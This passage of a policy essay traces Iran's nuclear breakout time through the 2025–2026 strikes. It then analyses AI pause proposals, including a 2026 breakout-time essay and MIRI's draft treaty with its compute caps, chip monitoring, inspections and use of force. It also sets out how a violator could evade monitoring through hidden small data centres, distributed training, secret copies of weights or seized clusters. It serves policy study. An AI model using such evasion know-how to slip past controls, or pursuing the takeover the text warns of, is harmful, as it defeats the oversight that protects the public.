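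Iran took these steps openly and told the IAEA about them in advance. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, more than 6,100 working IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced machines. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The Arms Control Association saw the steps as bargaining pressure, since Iran had kept them reversible and offered to undo them in exchange for sanctions relief. In the same month, the US State Department reported that Iran was not working on a weapon.

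Breakout time fell much further once Iran enriched to higher levels. In April 2021, days after sabotage damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Nearly all the enrichment work is done by that point. By the standard formula, turning 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth at 90 percent takes only about 60 more units of enrichment work. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do that in about a week, not counting the time to reconnect them. By early 2023 Iran had more than 70 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for one bomb, and in July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put breakout time at one or two weeks.

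The other parties had years to respond and mostly did not use them. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process on January 14, 2020. The first stage was supposed to take 15 days, but they extended it on January 23 and then indefinitely on February 4 (Iran Watch, *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*). Later that year the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, claiming in a letter to the Security Council (United Nations, 2020) that it still had the right to do so after leaving the deal. Most of the council rejected the claim.

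The Europeans gave notice on August 28, 2025, a few weeks before their power to do so expired, and the UN sanctions returned on September 28. The 30-day mechanism worked on schedule, but the Europeans triggered it six years after Iran's first breaches. Critics of the deal had predicted that governments would find reasons not to use it. The Europeans held off because the United States had broken its side first and they hoped to bring both countries back. Setting a deadline for each step of a complaint does not ensure that a government will make one.

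The dispute continued after the sanctions returned. A letter circulated at the United Nations (2025) argued that a government must go through the deal's own dispute steps before notifying the Security Council. China and Russia rejected the restored sanctions, so two of the countries best able to trade with Iran were unwilling to enforce them.

### Force before sanctions

Israel and the United States bombed Iran before the sanctions returned. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on June 12, 2025, for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared locations. Israel attacked the next day and continued until June 24, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month. This chronology comes from the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian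 news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

It is uncertain how much the strikes lengthened Iran's breakout time. *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?* (Nephew, 2025) reports that a leaked early American assessment put the increase at only a few months, while Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed much more. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants but left it unclear what had happened to the enriched uranium.

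Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. In September they signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled it in November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. The first strikes of this second war killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the war has not formally ended.

Trump justified the second war partly by breakout time. Within days of the war's first strikes, he said that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Maloney (2026), in *Obama's Iran Nuclear Deal Was Working. Trump Tore It Up*, calls that timeline greatly exaggerated and says Trump's reasons for the attack shifted. Two weeks might once have been a reasonable estimate for producing the material for a weapon. Trump applied it to a finished weapon, after the earlier strikes had wrecked the known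 plants.

### Whether short breakout time caused the strikes

From about 2023, a government that learned of an Iranian dash from 60 percent uranium to weapons grade could not have hoped to stop it with sanctions. Breakout time had fallen to days or weeks, and snapback alone would have taken 30 days. The simple explanation for the use of force, that nothing slower could work any longer, is therefore partly right.

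But for more than two years after that, nobody launched a major attack on the nuclear plants. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, and Iran had to expect that they would notice a dash for a bomb and that airstrikes would follow. Fast detection and the threat of force seem to have been enough to keep an uneasy balance, even with almost no margin.

Earlier, in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months and falling, and officials in Washington and allied capitals called for military action. Nephew recalls that no one could explain how strikes would permanently stop Iran without regime change, and the United States opened secret talks instead. The United States left the resulting deal in 2018, even though Iran's breakout time was then a full year.

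The second war is the hardest case for the simple explanation because the June 2025 strikes had probably lengthened breakout time. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the plants damaged in 2025 or 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Uncertainty may be part of the reason for the war, since with no inspectors in place, a fearful government could assume that Iran had a hidden plant and a short breakout time.

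An attack in 2025 also carried less risk than one two years earlier, because in 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. The IAEA board's finding gave the attackers a public argument as well. Short breakout time was therefore one of several reasons for the attacks. It ruled out the slower responses to a dash for a bomb and made an early attack easier to defend in public, but it does not explain their timing.

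### Breakout time without inspectors

As of November 2026, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the IAEA cannot confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 60 percent stock would be enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted material, but it has not said that Iran did so.

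The number of working centrifuges is just as uncertain. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that its exact location remains unconfirmed, although diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex where Iran has stored 60 percent uranium. The agency is now "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Even a small plant would be enough, because about 500 IR-1 centrifuges starting with 60 percent uranium could produce one bomb's worth in two months.

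The strikes probably lengthened breakout time by destroying centrifuges, which makes the timing condition easier to meet, but they also lengthened the detection delay, which makes it harder to meet. The delay was perhaps days at a declared plant, and now nobody knows how long it is. A country that has lost most of its centrifuges may still have more time to work undetected than it had before.

Diplomacy has done little to restore access. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Talks on new limits have not got going since the fighting eased, and on November 12 Trump suggested that he did not need a deal to end the war. Iran's deputy foreign minister said the same week that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands. On November 19, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium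 raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were again calling on Iran to readmit the inspectors.

Restoring the full year of breakout time would also be difficult under a new agreement. Even before the wars, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that returning to the letter of the old deal would give much less confidence than in 2015, because Iran had made so much progress since. Iran's engineers would still know how to build better centrifuges even if it gave up the ones it has. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post by strategicsimplicity, estimates that even a deal removing every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would give a breakout time of only six or seven months. That estimate assumes that Iran has other centrifuges ready to install, which inspectors would have to rule out.

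## A 2026 proposal to set an AI pause by breakout time

In September 2026 one writer proposed, in a short online essay, that governments design an AI pause the way negotiators had designed the Iran deal, by choosing a breakout time and then working out what limits would achieve it. He wrote the sketch quickly so that people would have it before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month, and he warns that parts of it are probably underspecified.

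The AI policy researcher Brundage had already compared monitoring AI with monitoring Iran's nuclear programme in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, published in June 2025. He described Iran's breakout time and doubted that inspectors could follow AI as closely. He thought they would struggle to keep track of the hundred largest data centres or the hundred best models, or to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research. The 2026 proposal goes further by using breakout time to decide which models a treaty should allow.

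### Setting the limit by the time left

Most pause proposals freeze companies at their current level, ban models above some dangerous level, or cap chips and training compute. According to the 2026 proposal, none of these accounts for a model that is harmless in itself but puts its owner within easy reach of a dangerous one. The proposal would therefore allow a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need a long time to produce a dangerous one.

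He defines danger as an AI that could take control from humans on its own, or one that would let individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. His target uses two narrower end points, fully automated AI research and the ability to carry out biological attacks, for instance by helping someone create and release a deadly new virus. Breakout time ends at whichever comes first. If a violator could get AI help with a virus within a year, breakout time is one year, even if automated research is five years away.

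Breakout time shrinks faster than models improve, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the proposal's example, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. If the earlier stretch takes 12 months and the later one six, a treaty that allows models at 60 percent has a breakout time of 18 months, and one that allows models at 80 percent has six. Neither model is dangerous, but allowing the better one cuts the breakout time by two thirds.

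### Why two to three years

The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, compared with one year for Iran, because AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment and estimates are more likely to be wrong. He would rather plan for three years and turn out to have one than plan for one year and turn out to have four months.

In the first version of the earlier invented example, detection, decision and shutdown took six months. That would fit within an estimated breakout time of one year, but if the true time were a third of that, or four months, the shutdown would come two months late. With the same error, a two-year target would leave eight months, which is enough for the shutdown but less than the one-year minimum the author wants. A three-year target would leave a full year, so his argument supports three years better than two.

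He admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary. He notes that institutions are slow and that many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. He excludes the use of force against data centres from the essay, and does not add up how long detection, a decision and a response would take. Drafters would need that total to know whether three years was too long or too short.

### What determines breakout time for AI

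A violator's breakout time depends on the chips it holds, the best model weights it can get, what it knows about training methods, and how much of the research it can automate with AI.

More chips let a violator finish a training run sooner and try more experiments along the way. The author considers new chips easier to control than centrifuges. Most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but ASML builds only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on the German firm Zeiss for their optics. The machines are also hard to smuggle because each one, according to Mint, travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The large stock of chips that companies already own is harder to control.

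A violator can start from the weights of the best model it owns, steals or downloads. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on controlled servers and sell only access, but other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Better training methods produce the same model with less computing power. Inspectors cannot confiscate these methods, and as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* puts it, "Knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented." The proposal's author would ban research into more efficient algorithms, but he expects that some of this research would continue illegally and that the results would eventually become public.

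Because AI does part of the research, the other three factors are hard to treat separately. A violator with better weights can use a better AI for research, which may find methods that get more out of the same chips. An estimate of breakout time based on only one of the three is therefore unreliable.

### Trading models against chips

Several things determine breakout time, so a treaty can be looser on one if it is stricter on another. The author suggests that a pause allowing GPT-6, with a limit on each party's chips, might have about the same breakout time as one allowing Anthropic's older Fable 5 with twice as many chips. He offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. If it were true, and breakout time were inversely proportional to the number of chips, switching from Fable 5 to GPT-6 without lowering the chip limit would cut a two-year breakout time to one year.

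The authority running the pause must also be able to lower the limits. Suppose, he writes, that a treaty allows Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The authority should then seriously consider ordering the deletion of Model 8 and returning to Model 7. It could tighten the chip limit instead. Each chip would now do 20 percent more useful work, so offsetting the gain would mean giving up about one chip in six.

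If someone publishes an open-weight model above the limit, deleting copies cannot undo the release, so the proposal is to lower the chip limit to compensate. Governments would find it difficult to agree on such changes, because a government would have to surrender chips or destroy a valuable model over something a stranger had published. Breakout time would stay too short until it did.

### Why the author's figures point to deletion

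The author believes that, at the current rate of progress, fully automated AI research is one to two years away. If a pause froze every company where it stands, a violator who could keep up that rate would need only one to two years to get there, which is less than the target breakout time. His "gut instinct" is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. He concedes that a pause could keep GPT-6, but with less room for error.

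Deleting the leaders' models would also slow companies that rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The author says Chinese companies depend on it heavily. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly helped the Chinese company Moonshot build its open-weight model Kimi K3, but that it accounts for nowhere near all of the model's quality. After a deletion, companies could not collect new answers from the deleted models, but they would keep the ones they already had.

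But deletion can set a violator back only to the level of the best open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the British AI Security Institute says published weights pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since people can copy them freely and run them in private. The author puts open-weight models six to eight months behind closed ones. If a violator needed the same time to close that gap, deleting every model better than the best open-weight one would raise his estimate from one to two years to between 18 and 32 months.

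### How far behind open-weight models are

Most recent estimates of the gap are about four to seven months, a little less than the author assumed. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gets 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but the report's figure is close to Epoch's.

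The gap is wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking ability. The British institute found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and about seven on a simulated attack on a company network, though it treats the second result as weaker evidence because that test used fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute's estimate had been six to ten months.

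Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would widen the gap from four months to nearly eight, which would make the author's figure plausible again. The same analysis also describes a possible error in the other direction. Outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

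The newest figure is lower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On that measure, anyone could by early December download a model about as good as the best closed models were on September 1, the start of the month in which the author proposed deleting them. One score does not prove that the open and closed models are equally useful for research, but it suggests that deletion loses much of its value within months unless the pause also stops new open releases.

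The table adds the gap to the author's two estimates for automated research, assuming a violator recovers lost progress at the original pace.

| Gap between closed and open models | Breakout time if automated research is 12 months away | Breakout time if it is 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 28 months |
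| 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 8 months | 20 months | 32 months |

None of these reaches three years, and none reaches two under the shorter estimate. The true gain from deletion is probably even smaller, because people who have already built a model know what worked.

Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from limiting chips. The one-to-two-year estimate is for companies with very large data centres, and a violator with fewer chips would be slower. If progress were proportional to chips, halving them would turn 18 months into 36. Research also depends on people and ideas, so doubling the time would probably require a deeper cut. A hidden project might face such a cut anyway, since it would have to stay below the roughly 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably find. *Is a pause enforceable?* adds that active concealment may raise that threshold.

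### How close automated research is

The assumed time until automated research affects the result more than the open-weight gap does. If automated research were five years away, a pause could meet the author's target without deleting anything, but if it were six months away, even deleting every closed model would fall far short of it.

People at Anthropic give estimates similar to his. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay excerpted by Lockwood that AI may be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Rodriguez reports that an Anthropic cofounder thinks this could happen in 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as writing on November 30 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future. Since these estimates all come from one company, their agreement is weak evidence.

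Anthropic's published figures show that AI does much of the company's programming. Scientific American reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, up from a few percent before early 2025, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. But research also requires someone to choose which experiments are worth running and judge the results, and engineers may ship more code simply because it has become easier to write. Anthropic also took these measurements itself, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet", and adds that it is not inevitable.

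The one-to-two-year estimate is therefore plausible but poorly supported. The uncertainty runs to years in either direction, while deletion adds months.

Restricting the use of AI in research is another way to lengthen the margin, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has modelled some mild versions. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better new model to improve future ones. The group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. A 14-day wait would gain about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep working rather than pause. Still, they suggest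 that a treaty that limited only training runs would gain very little time, which supports the author's wish to restrict research as well.

### Whether inspectors could confirm deletion

Inspectors could watch a company wipe its servers, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model's weights. Uranium can't be copied, so Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped abroad. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they would fit on a single ordinary hard drive. Zvi thinks that Mythos is probably larger, but the drives needed to hold even a model several times the size of Kimi K3 would fit in a suitcase.

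The owner of a hidden copy would need relatively few chips to run it. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 requires 64 or more AI chips. If these are roughly equal to H100s, an undetected site with 10,000 H100s could run about 150 copies at once. That would be enough to use a supposedly deleted model for research without building a site that satellites would reliably detect. Anthropic, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), describes the temptation: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

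Governments have so far only taken models out of use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Anyone can check such a withdrawal by trying to use the model, but the company still has the weights and can restore access.

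Deleting models might come to conflict with American law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would make large developers preserve model weights for investigators after serious incidents, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. Treaty drafters could reconcile deletion with preservation by placing sealed copies under joint guard. This form of custody would let the parties restore a model if they later judged it safe, but it would not solve the problem of secret copies.

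### Who would lose by it

Other pause proposals are less restrictive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), preserves access to current AI applications that it treats as safe. The October plan for a ten-year pause would also keep approved models running. Companies and the public would accept either plan more readily than losing tools they already use, but by the author's argument, the models left in use would also help a violator.

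The loss would fall unevenly between countries. The models he names for deletion are all American, while many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and would survive. The United States would give up most of its lead, and China would have only America's word that no copies remained. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused a similar request to rely on American good faith. A treaty that lengthened breakout time mainly by limiting chips would spread the loss more evenly, and inspectors can at least count chips.

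## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The September 2026 proposal starts from a target breakout time and looks for limits that would produce it. The draft treaty that MIRI published on November 18, 2025 has no target breakout time. Its four authors think nobody can tell how much training makes a model dangerous, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore set the limits below the level where they expect danger, and let countries use force against anyone who exceeds them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, one of the four compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog (Scher, 2025).

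The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting for proof that a model could do this would be unsafe, so Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. As under the 1946 plan, inspectors therefore do not have to prove the developer's intent.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Under the Council, a technical body with a director-general would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. Other countries would join later, though MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, says the Council may never have more than its two founding members.

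### What the draft limits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical AI |
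| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times as much to train, and MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. The agreement would let people keep using those models. It limits post-training separately because many of the models' weights are public. Governments can't take public weights back, but they can try to stop anyone from improving the models much.

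Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect few individuals. The version Scher presented in August 2025 set it at eight. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or a fast network connection, which stops an owner from avoiding the threshold by listing a large cluster as several small ones. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move to a monitored site, and their owners would then use them remotely.

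Article V gives each country 120 days to find and gather all these clusters, but the draft's appendix sets a slower schedule. Inspectors would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years for the rest. The slower schedule is more plausible, but it leaves many small clusters outside the system at the start. After that, countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

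At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips run permitted models and do not train forbidden ones. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match.

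Much of this technology is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace them. The draft therefore starts with inspectors on site. If they cannot confirm what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

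### How long a forbidden run takes

The limits on chips and on training fit together through a simple formula:

*training time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)*

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion (roughly 10¹⁵) operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the draft's standard. If developers achieve 40 percent of that, 16 chips together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

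MIRI estimates that the same 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the treaty's compute limit. It assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and run at 50 percent of top speed. Together, these assumptions make the run two and a half times as fast as in the longer estimate. MIRI's estimate is the better guide to when a violator would cross the limit, because the draft agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

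| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40 percent) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50 percent) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (16-bit, 40 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | About 500 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | About 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 29 days |

Crossing the 10²⁴ FLOP line violates the agreement but does not complete a breakout, because the institute expects models of that size to be harmless with 2025 methods. Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for a dangerous model, so the last column is only an illustration. The formula covers only a single successful run. Gathering data and trying out methods would take a violator longer, while starting from an existing model's weights would save time.

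Hiding a project makes it much slower, because a site must be small to be hard to find. The institute's researchers are unsure whether intelligence services could find data centres of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to detect. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month, but would need eight years for a training run 100 times that size.

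MIRI chose the 16-chip threshold to make illegal large runs impractically slow. It does that for training new models, but it is less effective against post-training. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without inspection, would reach the 10²³ post-training limit in about six months, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions, so someone willing to wait could use them to improve an existing model illegally.

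A government could also spread a project over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if together they were as efficient as a single cluster. In practice, slow connections between sites would make them less efficient, and the draft bans research into training methods that get around this. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to try spreading out its training, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

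### Why seizure is the fast route

Gathering chips at known sites makes secret cheating harder, but it also gives a government willing to cheat openly a ready supply of them. The government could expel inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s in the evening and pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by the next morning. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month. The government might first have to replace slow network connections that inspectors had installed, and the draft does not estimate how long that would take.

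The other parties would know about a violation at once, as with an atomic plant under the 1946 plan. But a violator of that plan would still have needed about a year to make bombs. A data centre that runs AI models every day already has nearly everything it needs for training, so breakout would probably take weeks.

MIRI considers the objection that leaving the chips in existence makes breakout time too short. It estimates that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI still prefers to keep the chips, because people benefit from using them and because it is optimistic that good verification and a firm will to enforce the treaty would be enough. It would let the Council cap yearly chip production to keep a violator's potential stock small, and it notes that other countries could more easily disable chips gathered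 in a few places.

Remote off-switches on the chips could make the response much faster. Article VII allows for them, but they would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. The draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal security mechanisms for chips, with weaker ones available in months. But that estimate assumes that states would tamper in secret and face major consequences if caught. Off-switches that survive an open seizure would probably be harder to build. Until they exist, custody under the treaty would be largely nominal, because the host government could expel the inspectors.

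### Better algorithms shorten every figure

The training times assume that a dangerous model will always take the same number of operations. According to MIRI, the number needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take a seized site with 100,000 chips 10 days to train next year instead of 29, and about 3 days the year after. The hidden site with 1,000 chips would need under three years next year instead of eight, and less than 11 months the year after.

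To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After about four years, it would have to cover a good home computer. The authors doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to a study the draft cites. Another jump of that size, which might come without warning, would shorten the month-long run to about four days.

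Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them. Research on uses such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body would test new models trained within the limits to see whether small runs were producing more capable models than before. If they were, that would suggest that forbidden research was continuing or that the limits needed tightening.

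It is doubtful that anyone could enforce such a ban on research. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations, and other countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher calls this part a weak point and describes the approach as throwing many methods at the problem and hoping that it works. A few people could explore a new approach to AI on ordinary computers without attracting attention.

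The ban also assumes that people do the research. If AI models do it, inspectors must find out what permitted models are working on at permitted sites. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem good enough to make this a serious concern. That assessment is harder to rely on after Anthropic's later reports of how much of its programming is done by Claude. The draft would allow models like Claude to keep running.

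If research made smaller runs dangerous, the director-general could lower the limits immediately, but the new limits would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them.

### Settling a dispute in days

Article XI sets out what happens when one country suspects another of a violation. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection of the suspected site. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

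The fixed steps add up to six days, compared with 65 for restoring sanctions under the Iran deal. The authors hope this is fast enough for countries to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, though they say the five days may need to be shortened.

The Council's deliberations have no deadline. If they took two weeks, the whole procedure would last 20 days. A seized site with 100,000 chips would still need nine days to finish a 10²⁶ run in 16-bit arithmetic, which might be enough time to cut its power. Under MIRI's faster assumptions, the run would have ended eight days before the ruling.

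A larger problem is that an accused country may be able to block the ruling against it. The Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft also requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, which probably include a finding that a country has broken the treaty. It therefore gives the two countries with the most chips the kind of protection that Baruch's plan and the Iran deal's snapback were meant to remove.

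According to the paper, the rules reflect who holds power over AI, and neither founding member would be likely to join without a veto. The draft partly compensates for the vetoes by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving both everything the technical body learns. Each can then reach its own verdict without the Council. When one founding member suspects the other, the decision delay will therefore depend on how quickly its government decides and whether it is prepared to act alone.

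### Protective Actions

Article XII allows any country in the agreement to take what the draft calls Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The target can be a member, a country that never joined, or a private group.

The permitted means include cyber sabotage of AI development, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, governments must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But sanctions take months to do damage, and a training run in a seized data centre might finish in weeks. Nearly every open breakout by a government would be an emergency, so in practice other governments would use force early, even though the draft calls it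 a last resort.

The country using force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government, and would have to stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. Afterwards, the Council would review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

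MIRI justifies such drastic powers by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even one successful breakout would be too many. The world survived a few countries acquiring nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but MIRI does not think it would survive a single superintelligence built with present methods. MIRI also thinks that governments alarmed enough to sign would be tempted to use force anyway, and that written rules would deter violators and make abuse harder. The threat of force has to deter even leaders who believe that superintelligence would benefit them.

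The institute's researchers cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for attacking a violator's facilities. They acknowledge that these cases show only that governments can carry out such attacks, not that the attacks will work. The 2025 strikes ended inspections in Iran and left the IAEA unable to locate the enriched uranium. Similarly, an attack on a data centre could destroy the chips but miss a copy of the partly trained model, which the violator could go on training elsewhere.

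### Objections to the use of force

The draft could produce false alarms because it does not define "credible evidence" and Article II allows governments to treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That would include a run by a company that carelessly trained a model with two thirds of the computing used for DeepSeek-V3. The proportionality requirement should prevent a missile strike in such a case, but each government would judge for itself what was proportionate.

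The best answer to this objection is the rule that operators must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. A site that kept drawing full power after such an order would be openly defying the treaty, so nobody would have to guess what its chips were doing. This rule helps only at declared sites. Elsewhere, a building that uses a lot of electricity might be a secret data centre or an aluminium smelter, and the Institute proposes sending inspectors to smelters to check. If the host refused them entry, other governments would have no safe way to test their suspicion.

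The draft gives every member the right to act, but few have the bombers or cyber forces to do so. A strong country could exaggerate a threat to justify crippling a competitor's data centres. Any member can complain about such an attack, and the Council can respond by calling for sanctions or demanding that the offender give up chips. But if the offender sits on the Council, it can presumably veto the finding. These safeguards would be weaker against the United States or China than against most members.

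Countries outside the agreement would have even less protection, since they would face attack under rules they had never accepted. The draft justifies such attacks by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

Enforcing Article XII could escalate to nuclear war, because the largest data centres are likely to be in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate would be worth little in the most important case, where a government has seized its own data centres, because that government would already have broken the treaty. The institute answers that the alternative is worse, and compares the danger of one superintelligence to that of a large nuclear war. Readers who share that view may accept the risk of a limited conflict, but anyone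 who thinks the danger is smaller or less certain has good reason to reject the article.

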